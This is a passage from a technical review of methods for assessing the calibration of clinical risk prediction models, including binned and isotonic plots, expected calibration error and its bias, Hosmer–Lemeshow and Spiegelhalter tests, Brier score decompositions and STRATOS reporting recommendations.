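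Bins with few patients produce points that are mostly noise. In *Diagnostic Gap in Rural Maternal Health*, a study of a model for high blood pressure disorders of pregnancy in a Honduran hospital, the model seemed to overestimate risks above 0.7, but those bins held few women and had wide confidence intervals. Equal-count bins spread patients evenly, but if the dataset is small, every bin is still small. *Development and internal validation of a radiomics-clinical combined model*, which describes a model of how breast cancer in the lymph nodes responds to chemotherapy, reports about 12 patients in each tenth of its validation set and advises caution in interpreting those groups. If 12 patients each have a true risk of 30%, there is about a 98% chance that between 1 and 7 of them will have the event, so even a perfectly calibrated model could easily give an observed rate anywhere from 8% to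 58%.

When patients with the same predicted risk fall on both sides of an equal-count bin's edge, the observed rates can depend on how the software splits them. Suppose an analyst sorts 100 patients by risk and splits them into two bins of 50, but patients 41 to 60 all have a predicted risk of 12%. Six of those 20 had the event, as did two of the 40 patients with lower risks. Ten of the tied patients must go in each bin. If the software assigns them in file order, the lower bin could have anywhere from two to eight events, so its observed rate could be anywhere from 4% to 16% while its mean predicted risk stays the same. Keeping the tied patients together makes the result repeatable but leaves bins of 60 and 40.

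Many plots also leave out the number of patients in each bin, so a point based on 4,000 patients looks the same as one based on four. Xenopoulos and colleagues point out that two plots can look identical even though one model is much worse overall, because most of its patients are in the bins where it does badly.

Riley and colleagues warn that "grouping can be gamed", for example when an analyst changes the number of groups until the plot looks better.

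### Nine, ten and eleven bins

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 daily forecasts of the chance of rain in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three plots look very different, with a sharp upward spike where a bin with few forecasts happened to contain mostly rainy days.

Adding one bin has such a large effect because it moves every edge except 0 and 1. Nine bins have edges at 0.111, 0.222 and so on, while ten have them at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. With 92 forecasts, there are only about nine or ten per bin on average, so a few forecasts crossing an edge can change a bin's event rate considerably. Many clinical validation sets have thousands of patients, so their plots should be steadier, but Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan note that the instability can occur in large datasets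 too. They also found it in equal-count bins, usually because of tied forecasts at the edges.

Using more bins shows more detail but adds noise. With n patients in m equal-count bins, each bin has n/m patients, so the squared error due to chance is proportional to m/n. Wider bins average over a longer stretch of the true curve, and the squared error from this blurring is proportional to 1/m². The total squared error is smallest when m grows in proportion to n^(1/3), so a study with eight times as many patients should use only about twice as many bins. If the number of bins is fixed at ten, adding patients reduces the noise but not the blurring.

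This rule gives only a rate of growth, so an analyst cannot use it to choose between 8 and 12 bins in a particular study. The better choice depends on how steep the true curve is and where the patients lie along it.

### Isotonic calibration plots

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan solve this problem by using isotonic regression to choose the bins. Their CORP plot (short for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm) graphs each patient's isotonic risk against the original predicted risk. Each block is a flat segment at its event rate, and straight lines join the segments. For the ten patients, the curve is flat at 0 from 0.05 to 0.10, at 1/3 from 0.20 to 0.40, at 1/2 from 0.55 to 0.65 and at 1 from 0.75 to 0.95.

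In the Niamey data, one set of forecasts came from a European weather model that runs 52 versions of each forecast and reports the share that predict rain. The isotonic curve was flat at 12.5% for forecasts from 17% to 38% and at 48.1% for forecasts from 40% to 81%, so a forecast of 80% meant about an even chance of rain. The long flat segments are also evidence of weak discrimination, because rain was no more frequent at higher forecasts within each segment.

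Two analysts with the same data will draw the same isotonic curve, since there is no bin count to choose. In simulations, this curve was closer to the true one than plots with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or equal-count plots whose number of bins grew with the sample. When the true curve was nearly flat, however, a very small number of bins did slightly better. A later paper, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), recommends the isotonic plot as one of three standard graphs for judging risk predictions, alongside the ROC curve and a plot of overall performance at every decision threshold. Its examples come from astrophysics, economics and social science.

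Two kinds of band can show the uncertainty in the curve. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal. To draw it, the software assumes that every predicted risk is right, simulates an outcome for each patient from that risk, refits the isotonic curve, and repeats the process many times. At each predicted risk, a 90% band covers the middle 90% of the refitted curves. If the real curve leaves the band, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve and indicates where the true curve probably lies. The software draws it by simulating outcomes from the isotonic risks instead of the predicted risks.

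In Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's simulations, both kinds of band covered the truth about as often as intended, or slightly more often. But simulating from isotonic risks works poorly at the ends of the curve. Patients 1 and 2 have isotonic risks of 0, so they stay event-free in every simulated dataset and the confidence band has no width there, even though the evidence about their risk is weak. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) points out that theorists have shown resampling to be unreliable for isotonic regression even in large samples.

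One proposed confidence band is valid at any sample size and assumes only that the event rate never falls as predicted risk rises. If patients are ordered by predicted risk, the event rate in any run of consecutive patients then lies, apart from chance, between the true risks of the run's first and last patients. Each run therefore gives an upper limit on true risk for everyone at or below its first patient and a lower limit for everyone at or above its last. The method computes exact limits for every possible run, widens them so that they all hold at once at the chosen confidence level, and keeps the tightest upper and lower limits at each predicted risk.

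The band is wide because so many limits must hold at once. A run of 300 event-free patients has an upper 95% limit of about 1% on its own, but about 6.5% in a study of 5,000 patients who all have different predicted risks. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues say the method needs at least 5,000 observations to give a usefully narrow band.

The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed events across groups of predicted risk, rejects almost any model if the sample is large enough. In a large dataset on low birth weight, it rejected a model whose confidence band contained the diagonal at every predicted risk. A magnified plot of the region below 10%, where the predictions mattered most, showed that the model was remarkably well calibrated there.

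Isotonic plots have weaknesses too. Where the true event rate falls as predicted risk rises, the curve shows only a flat segment, although the upper and lower limits of the 2022 band may cross there and reveal the problem. The exact 0s and 1s at the ends of the curve can exaggerate miscalibration. The bands also assume that cases are independent, which is doubtful for rain on successive days or repeated admissions of the same patient.

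An isotonic recalibration always looks perfect on this plot when the plot uses the same patients as the fit, so judging the recalibration requires separate test patients.

### Smoothed curves

Clinical statisticians more often replace the bins with a smooth curve. The most common method, loess, estimates the event rate at each predicted risk by fitting a small regression to patients with similar risks, weighting the closest most heavily. Unlike isotonic regression, it can produce a curve that falls. Its main setting is the span, the share of patients used for each estimate. Choosing the span involves much the same trade-off as choosing bin width, because a short span lets the curve follow chance fluctuations and a long one can flatten a real bend.

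Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, tried loess spans of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on simulated datasets in which the model was correct. Curves varied less between datasets with a longer span, and the choice of span mattered less as samples grew from 500 to 10,000 patients. With R's default span of 0.75, the curves were stable over the range of risk that contained most patients but unstable above it, to some extent even with 10,000 patients. When only 1% of patients had the event, samples of 500 or 1,000 were too small to judge calibration well.

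They also compared loess with ten equal-count groups. Averaged over 500 simulated datasets, the two methods led to the same conclusions, but the grouped points varied more between datasets. A single study has only one dataset, so this extra variation is a good reason to prefer the loess curve.

A modest calibration error can be hard to see even on a smooth curve. In another set of simulations, modelled on 8,634 patients hospitalised with heart failure, Austin and Steyerberg gave new patients true risks that were less extreme than the model predicted. When the true log-odds were 0.6 or 0.7 times the predicted ones, the curves clearly departed from the diagonal, but at 0.9 times the error was very hard to see. They say that reading the plot is partly subjective, because analysts can disagree about how large a departure matters.

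Restricted cubic splines, which join several polynomial pieces into one smooth curve, are the usual alternative to loess. Instead of a span, they require choosing how many pieces to use and where to join them. The documentation of the R package CalibrationCurves describes both methods, with loess as the package's default. Its worked example, on artificial data, shows how uncertain the end of a curve can be. At a predicted risk of 0.6%, the smoothed event rate is 5.0%, with confidence limits of 0 and 17.7%.

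Data from several hospitals complicate all of these curves, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) notes that there is no commonly accepted way to draw a calibration curve for such data and proposes three methods.

### Cumulative differences

Another kind of plot avoids both bins and smoothing by adding up the errors. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, sorts the cases by predicted risk and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction. If Yⱼ is the outcome of patient j and pⱼ their predicted risk, the height of the plot after k of the n patients is

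Cₖ = [(Y₁ − p₁) + (Y₂ − p₂) + … + (Yₖ − pₖ)] / n,

and the horizontal position is k/n. The slope of the line over any stretch is the event rate minus the mean predicted risk of the patients in that stretch. A rising line means that the risks there are too low, a falling line means that they are too high, and a level line means good calibration, whatever its height.

For the 10,000 patients whose errors cancelled in one bin, the line climbs with a slope of 0.02 across the first 5,000, reaches 0.010, and falls back to 0 across the other 5,000. Tygert draws a triangle at the start of the plot to show how far the line might drift by chance. The triangle's height is the square root of the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), divided by n, which is 0.0022 here. The line's peak is more than four times as high, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

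For the ten invented patients, the line is farthest from zero after patient 3, at 0.065. This is less than the triangle's height of 0.126, so the plot shows no sign of miscalibration.

Cumulative plots can show more than binned plots when samples are small. In one of Tygert's simulations with 100 cases, ordinary binned plots became hard to interpret, while the cumulative plot still had about the right slope for risks below 0.2 and above 0.8. Between those values, there was too little data to detect any error. But Tygert warns that a random walk often seems to drift when nothing is causing it, so only long, steep stretches are trustworthy. He concludes that the choice between cumulative and binned plots may be a matter of convenience and personal preference.

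Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, adapted the approach to clinical models and developed a formal test. If a model is calibrated, a rescaled version of the line behaves like Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random drift, so the probability that it strays a given distance from zero is known. Their test combines separate assessments of where the line ends, which depends on average risk, and how far it strays on the way. In simulations, it usually detected miscalibration more often than a test based only on the largest distance from zero. They suggest using it only when the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is at least 30, which required between 40 and 72 events in their simulations, depending on how common the event was.

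Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes models that decisively failed cumulative tests on big datasets even though their errors were small. A doctor needs to know how wrong the predicted risks are, and a p-value doesn't measure that.

The plot is also harder to read than an ordinary one. A doctor who wants to know how often the event occurred among patients with a predicted risk of 20% has to estimate a slope and add it to 20%.

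### Making a binned plot usable

A point in a binned plot is easy to explain. If 120 patients had predicted risks averaging 15% and 18 of them had the event, anyone can check the point by counting. Smoothed curves and running totals are less transparent, and a doctor without statistical training may reasonably trust the counts more. Riley and colleagues still regard a smoothed curve with a confidence interval as essential, and would allow grouped points only in addition. That is sound advice for a paper that validates a clinical model, since plotting both takes little extra work.

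A binned plot should state the number of patients and events in each bin and give a confidence interval for each event rate. These intervals would have made clear that the two-bin plot of the ten patients was unreliable. Riley and colleagues also ask for a histogram of the predicted risks beneath the plot, ideally split into patients with and without the event. They recommend a square plot with undistorted axes, because stretching one axis can hide miscalibration.

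Square axes from 0 to 1 leave little room for the low risks at which clinicians make many treatment decisions. A second square panel, running from 0 to 10% or 20% on both axes, enlarges this range without distortion. In the 10,000-patient example, a panel 10 cm wide that stopped at 10% would put the two equal-count points 2 cm from the diagonal instead of 2 mm.

The analyst should choose the bins before looking at the outcomes and report the rule, including how it handles tied risks and risks on a boundary. Tygert's simplest check is to redraw the plot with more and fewer bins. If a bump in the line disappears when the number of bins changes from 10 to 9 or 11, the placement of the bin edges probably caused it, and the analyst should not recalibrate the model to remove it.

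## Calibration error and the other numerical measures

Researchers often summarise a calibration plot in one number, most commonly the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE depends on the bins as much as the plot does, and it is usually above zero even when every predicted risk is correct. Several other measures avoid bins, but each misses some kinds of error.

### Expected calibration error

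To calculate the ECE, the analyst groups patients into bins, as for a calibration plot, and finds the gap between the event rate and the mean predicted risk in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. If bin b holds n_b of the n patients and has an event rate of ȳ_b and a mean predicted risk of p̄_b, then

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

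With two equal-width bins, the ten patients have gaps of 0.01 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.03. With five bins, the gaps are 0.075, 0.25, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.13. With ten bins, each patient has their own bin, so the gap is the distance between risk and outcome, and the ECE is 0.32. The ECE varies more than tenfold for the same predictions. Putting risks that fall on a bin edge in the lower bin also raises the five-bin ECE from 0.13 to 0.24.

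Researchers want to know the true ECE, which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines without bins, as the population average of the distance between a predicted risk and the event rate among people given exactly that risk. Binned ECE only estimates this value, and Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated" rather than "expected".

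ECE is in units of absolute risk, so it can look reassuring when the event is rare. If 2% of patients have the event and a model predicts zero risk for everyone, its ECE is only 0.02. Readers also can't tell from the ECE whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or whether the errors lie near a treatment cut-off.

### Cancellation and noise

With few bins, errors in opposite directions cancel. For the earlier 10,000 patients with predicted risks of 2% and 8%, every prediction was wrong by two percentage points, so the true ECE is 0.02, but ten equal-width bins give an ECE of 0.

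Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also showed that for any set of bins there is a possible population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, because in each bin the model's predictions are far too low for half the cases and far too high for the other half. They then measured the error of a recalibrated image-recognition model on 25,000 images. It was about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but at least twice that with more bins.

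With many bins and few patients, chance inflates the expected calibration error (ECE). The event rate in a small bin almost always differs from the mean predicted risk, and because the ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, these chance gaps add up instead of canceling.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the tradeoff between cancellation in wide bins and noise in narrow ones for models that predict a continuous quantity, such as blood pressure, rather than an event. In his example, the predictions go through 50 cycles of being too high and then too low across the scale, and the test set has 5,000 cases. With 10 or 50 equal-width bins, each bin covers a whole number of cycles, so the errors cancel and the measured error is zero. With more than 303 bins, noise prevents even the best test from keeping its false alarm and miss rates below a combined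 10%. That limit rises with the square of the sample size, so a study with half as many cases could use only about 75 bins. The formula does not apply directly to predicted risks of an event, but cancellation and noise affect those too.

### The noise floor

Chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero, and it is possible to work out how far above. Suppose a bin holds m patients who all have a true and predicted risk of p. Their observed event rate will vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations, so the expected gap in the bin is

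0.80 × √(p(1 − p)/m).

If n patients have risks spread evenly over ten equal-width bins, each bin holds n/10 patients. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over the bin centres (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) is 0.40, so the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is 0.80 × 0.40 × √(10/n), or almost exactly 1/√n. This noise floor is about 0.08 for 150 patients, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000, and it doubles when the number of bins quadruples. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a similar result for the squared version of the ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread risks, its average is at least 0.105 times the number of bins divided by the number of patients.

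*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) points out that the floor also depends on where the risks lie. It is lower when risks are close to 0 or 1, because the term √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5 at a risk of 50% but 0.14 at 2%. For 10,000 patients who all have a risk of about 2%, ten equal-count bins give a floor of 0.0035, which is still more than a sixth of the risk itself.

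For the ten patients, the floor can be worked out exactly by averaging over every possible set of outcomes.

| Equal-width bins | ECE of the ten patients | Average ECE if every predicted risk were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.32 on average, even though that value seems very high. An analyst can check a real ECE by simulating outcomes, as for a consistency band, and seeing how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one. An ECE of 0.08 would pass this check easily with 150 patients and fail it badly with 10,000.

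Because of the noise floor, a useless model can also have a lower ECE than a correct one. Suppose 150 patients have true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that gives each of them the correct risk has an expected ECE of about 0.08. A model that gives everyone 50% has an expected ECE of about 0.03, because all the patients fall in one bin, where chance errors average out.

Bootstrap confidence intervals have the same bias. To make one, the analyst redraws the patients at random many times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure each time. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women. After recalibration on the same women, its ECE was 0.017, but the 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.050 did not contain that estimate. Each redraw adds new chance variation to the variation already in the data, and the ECE counts both as miscalibration.

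### Correcting the bias

Weather forecasters developed the first widely used correction, which subtracts from each bin's squared gap an estimate of the part due to chance, ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1) for a bin of m patients. With two bins, the ten patients have squared gaps of 0.0001 and 0.0025, and the chance part is 0.04 in both. The corrected error is −0.039, so there is no sign of miscalibration beyond chance. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for this estimator and in direct proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

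Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulating outcomes from known calibration curves fitted to image-recognition models. The ordinary ECE was most biased when the model was perfectly calibrated. Equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins. They recommended either the forecasters' correction or a new method that keeps adding equal-count bins until the event rates stop rising from bin to bin. They also tested whether the bias affects decisions, by using each measure to choose between isotonic regression and two other recalibration methods for ten image models. The choice based on the ordinary ECE matched the choice based on their best estimate of the true error for three models, and the choice based on the new method matched it for seven.

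The binned ECE is biased upward because the analyst chooses the sign of each bin's error after seeing the outcomes. It equals the average of s × (outcome − predicted risk) over all patients, where s is +1 in bins where the event rate is above the mean predicted risk and −1 in the others, so no bin can lower the total. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead takes each patient's sign from a recalibration curve fitted to other patients. It uses cross-validation within the test set and averages s × (outcome − predicted risk) over the patients left out of each fit. When the curve gives the wrong sign, the patient's contribution is negative on average, so the estimate tends to be too low instead of too high. The curve only has to get the direction of each error right, so even a crude one can work well. The paper also proves that no estimator of calibration error can be unbiased, even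 in a very simple setting.

One comparison of 17 estimators used simulated data so that the true error was known. A calibration curve was fitted to the real outcomes of each of 176 models, which had been trained on 22 general (not specifically medical) datasets. That curve was treated as the truth, and new outcomes were drawn from it. Most estimators that used the same cases for fitting and evaluation were too high in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. V-ECE and its variants were too high in 13% to 34%, and the median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error. However, V-ECE's errors were about as large as those of an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins. Ordinary estimators were also better at ranking the eight models on each dataset by calibration, probably because an upward bias shared by all eight changes their order little. V-ECE is more useful for judging whether a single model is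 miscalibrated at all, because it usually underestimates the error. Most of these models were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the results give little information about badly calibrated ones.

### Maximum calibration error and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends it when large errors are dangerous, because an average can hide them. For the ten patients, it is 0.05 with two bins, 0.25 with five and 0.80 with ten. The largest gap usually comes from the bin most distorted by chance, so this measure is even more sensitive to noise than the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 150 patients with evenly spread risks would typically have a maximum error of about 0.2 over ten bins.

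The Hosmer–Lemeshow test turns the bins into a p-value. If a bin of N patients has O observed events and E expected events (the sum of the predicted risks), the test statistic is the sum over bins of

(O − E)² / (E × (1 − E/N)).

In a perfectly calibrated model, each bin contributes about 1 on average. For the ten patients, the statistic is 0.07 with two bins (p = 0.97), 1.44 with five (p = 0.92) and 8.50 with ten (p = 0.58). The p-values come from a chi-squared distribution, which is only a rough guide when bins are this small.

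That distribution has as many degrees of freedom as there are bins when the model is tested on new patients, but two fewer when it is tested on the patients used to build it (Fan, Pennello and colleagues, 2025, *Calzone*). Researchers often overlook this difference, and the US Food and Drug Administration calibration package described in the paper subtracts two by default. With ten bins, subtracting two for new patients raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 11%.

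The test's larger problem is its sensitivity to sample size, which made it reject the well-calibrated low birth weight model. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of 10% and 11% have the event. With 1,000 patients in a single bin, the statistic is 1.1 and the p-value is 0.29. With 100,000 patients, the statistic is 111 and the p-value is practically zero, although the model's error is the same. In small studies, researchers often treat a high p-value as proof of good calibration when the test had too few patients to detect a problem. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated for these reasons, and because neither the statistic nor the p-value shows the size or direction of the errors.

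### Spiegelhalter's Z

David Spiegelhalter proposed a test without bins in 1986. If every predicted risk p is correct, a patient's expected squared error is p(1 − p), so it is possible to calculate what the Brier score should be and compare it with the actual score. The ten patients should have a Brier score of 0.1585 and have one of 0.1615. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives

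Z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)),

where y is the outcome. For a calibrated model, Z behaves like a standard normal variable in large samples, so values beyond about ±2 suggest miscalibration. For the ten patients it is 0.05. (The formula printed in *Calzone* leaves out the square root in the denominator.)

Because of the factor (1 − 2p), Z can miss calibration errors. The factor is zero at a risk of 50%, so errors there don't affect Z, and it is negative above 50%. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 30% and an event rate of 20%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 70% and an event rate of 60%. The model overestimates everyone's risk by ten points, but the errors in the two halves cancel, and Z is around zero however many patients there are. Comparing the average predicted risk with the overall event rate would reveal the error.

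### Calibration intercept and slope

The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) compares the number of events that occurred with the sum of the predicted risks. ADNEX predicted about 353 malignant tumours among the 894 women, and 434 had one, a ratio of 1.23. The calibration intercept is the constant that would have to be added to every patient's predicted log-odds to make the totals match. For ADNEX it was 0.81, which multiplies every patient's odds by 2.25 and turns a predicted risk of 10% into 20%. A positive intercept means that the predicted risks are too low on average.

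The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are too spread out. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted log-odds alone. If the true log-odds are half the predicted ones, the slope is 0.5, and the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low. Overfitted models typically have slopes below 1. The ADNEX slope was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 1.05. Fan and colleagues reverse the directions, taking slopes above 1 and positive intercepts to indicate overconfidence, which matters when interpreting the output of their package.

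For the ten patients, the estimated intercept is 0.13 and the slope is 1.03. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.2 to 2.3, which is compatible with anything from a useless score to one that is much too cautious.

The calibration intercept and slope describe miscalibration as a straight line on the log-odds scale, so they can miss a curved pattern. For example, four equal groups could have predicted risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% and event rates of 14%, 20%, 80% and 86%. The intercept would be 0 and the slope 0.99, but the predictions would be off by seven percentage points on average.

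### The integrated calibration index

The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces the bins of the ECE with a smooth calibration curve. It is the average distance, over all patients, between the predicted risk and the height of the curve at that risk. Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*, define three related measures: E50 is the median distance, E90 is the distance that 90% of patients fall below, and Emax is the largest distance. Using the isotonic curve as the smooth curve for the ten patients gives an ICI of 0.10, an E50 of 0.08 and an Emax of 0.25. Patient 8, whose risk goes from 0.75 to 1, has the largest distance.

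The ICI requires no bin edges, but it depends on the smoothing, and a curve that follows chance fluctuations raises the index. In large datasets it is often close to the ECE. For ADNEX before recalibration, the ICI was 0.094 and the ECE 0.091. A related measure, the estimated calibration index, averages the squared distances and so gives more weight to large errors.

Many clinical models predict an event within a period, such as a heart attack within 10 years, but some patients leave the study before the period ends, so their outcomes are unknown. An ordinary smooth calibration curve would therefore be wrong. Austin and colleagues instead estimate the curve with a survival model and calculate the ICI at a chosen time. In their simulations, a Cox model with spline curves was slightly better when the risk model was correct, and a more flexible hazard regression was usually more accurate when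 the risk model was wrong. A model can be well calibrated at one year and badly calibrated at ten, so a study needs a separate ICI for each time point that matters to doctors.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins or smoothing. Both are strictly proper, so only the true probabilities give the best expected score. But Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, stress that both measure overall prediction quality, and calibration is only part of that. A badly calibrated model that separates patients well can have a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated model that barely separates them.

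The Brier score also depends on how common the event is. A model that gives everyone the overall event rate scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.0099 when 1% do, so a score of 0.05 would be excellent in the first case and worse than the constant prediction in the second. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's score by the constant prediction's score and subtracting the result from 1. It is 0 for a model that does only as well as the constant prediction and 1 for a perfect model. The ten patients have a scaled score of 1 − 0.1615/0.25, or 0.35, and ADNEX had 0.47.

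Scaling the Brier score doesn't make it comparable between populations. The mean squared error is 0.186 among the five patients with the event and 0.137 among the five without. If a hospital's patients had the same distribution of predictions within each group but only 10% had the event, the Brier score would be 0.1 × 0.186 + 0.9 × 0.137, or 0.142. The model would therefore do worse than predicting 10% for everyone, which would score 0.09, even though its AUC would be unchanged.

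### Splitting the Brier score

Statisticians have tried since the 1970s to divide the Brier score into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to poor separation of patients. Dimitriadis and colleagues do this with isotonic regression in their CORP approach. For the ten patients, their method compares the Brier scores before and after isotonic regression (0.1615 and 0.1167) with 0.25, the score from predicting the 50% event rate for everyone.

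Miscalibration is the improvement that isotonic regression brings, 0.1615 − 0.1167 = 0.045. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated risks are than the constant prediction, 0.25 − 0.1167 = 0.133. Uncertainty is the score of the constant prediction, 0.25, which depends on the patients and not on the model. The model's Brier score is then

0.045 − 0.133 + 0.25 = 0.1615 (with rounding).

The same method works for any proper score. The log loss of the ten patients splits into 0.149 − 0.364 + 0.693 = 0.478.

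The parts can show whether a model's problem is miscalibration or weak discrimination. For the rain forecasts in Niger, the European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the average frequency of rain. Its miscalibration was 0.066 and its discrimination 0.044. A corrected version of the same forecasts scored better, at 0.232, because its miscalibration was only 0.018, though its discrimination was also lower, at 0.030. Isotonic recalibration would lower the original forecasts' score to 0.200, better than the 0.214 the corrected version would get from the same treatment. The recalibrated scores are for the same 92 days used for fitting, so the gains would probably be smaller on new days.

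Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the scores, so the CORP method classifies some calibration error as a lack of discrimination. For example, the three groups among the earlier 900 patients had event rates of 20%, 5% and 35%. If their predicted risks are 5%, 20% and 35%, the Brier score is 0.16. Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition uses the actual event rate at each predicted risk, and gives 0.015 for both miscalibration and discrimination. Isotonic regression pools the first two groups at 12.5%, which leaves each 7.5 points from its true rate. This removes only 0.01125 of the error, and the CORP method gives 0.01125 for both miscalibration and discrimination. The remaining 0.00375 is also calibration error, since the first group's predicted risks are too low and the second group's are too high, but no non-decreasing recalibration can remove it.

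The two decompositions agree when event rates rise with the predicted risk. Murphy's is misleading when almost every patient has a different predicted risk, as in most clinical models. For the ten patients, the event rate at each predicted risk is 0 or 1, so the entire Brier score of 0.1615 is counted as miscalibration and the model's discrimination appears perfect. CORP prevents this by requiring that the estimated event rate never fall as the predicted risk rises. Its miscalibration term is still biased upward, because it can never be negative and is therefore above zero on average even for a perfectly calibrated model.

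Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, divide the score differently, to show what recalibration can't repair. In their example, half the patients have a true risk of 90% and half 10%, and a feature available to the model distinguishes the two groups. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that used the feature would score 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is due to information missing from the first model's predictions, which no function of those predictions can recover.

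### What the STRATOS authors recommend

The work on ADNEX by Van Calster and colleagues was part of STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on statistical methods for medical research. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December. It assesses 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the harms of wrong decisions correctly, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both.

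ADNEX shows why the first requirement matters. Recalibration brought its predicted risks much closer to the observed rates and improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. But accuracy, the share of women classified correctly, fell from 0.79 to 0.69 at the usual 10% cut-off. After recalibration, more women had predicted risks above 10%, so the model missed fewer cancers but flagged more benign tumours. Accuracy counts both errors equally, although a 10% cut-off implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as flagging a benign tumour.

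The authors recommend that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit (which weighs the patients a model correctly flags against those it flags unnecessarily), and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. They don't object to researchers also reporting the ECE, ICI, O:E ratio, intercept or slope, but consider these numerical measures inessential because each describes only part of a model's calibration. For example, a model can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another, which is easy to see on a plot but not in an average. Like Riley and colleagues, they prefer a smoothed plot with confidence intervals.

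They make an exception for a model tested on the population it was developed in. The average risk is then usually about right and the main danger is overfitting, so the calibration slope alone is acceptable. They also consider the Brier score and log loss more convenient for comparing models than for judging a single one.

They are too generous in classifying the ECE as strictly proper. A model that gives everyone the overall event rate has a true ECE of zero, just like the correct model, and in a small sample its estimated ECE is likely to be lower. A researcher who chooses between models or recalibration methods by ECE alone could therefore pick one that barely separates high-risk from low-risk patients. Reporting the Brier score or log loss on the same test patients guards against this.

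## What calibration measures show that discrimination measures do not

Calibration measures detect errors in predicted risks that the AUC does not. Net benefit, which evaluates the decisions based on a model, gives an idea of how much these errors harm patients.

### Why the AUC depends only on rank

Suppose an analyst replaces every score S with g(S), where g is a strictly increasing function, so that a higher score always gets a higher new value. For a patient with the event (score S₁) and a patient without it (score S₀), g(S₁) > g(S₀) exactly when S₁ > S₀, and g(S₁) = g(S₀) exactly when S₁ = S₀. Therefore

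P(g(S₁) > g(S₀)) + ½ P(g(S₁) = g(S₀)) = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀),

and the AUC stays the same. Isotonic regression is non-decreasing but has flat stretches, so it can change the AUC, though only through the ties it creates.

Halving the ten patients' predicted risks keeps them in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.84 even though the mean risk falls to 0.24. The Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.25, the same score a model would get by giving all ten patients a risk of 50%.

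Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Dividing its predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but surgeons using any reasonable cut-off would then advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

### Net benefit and decision curves

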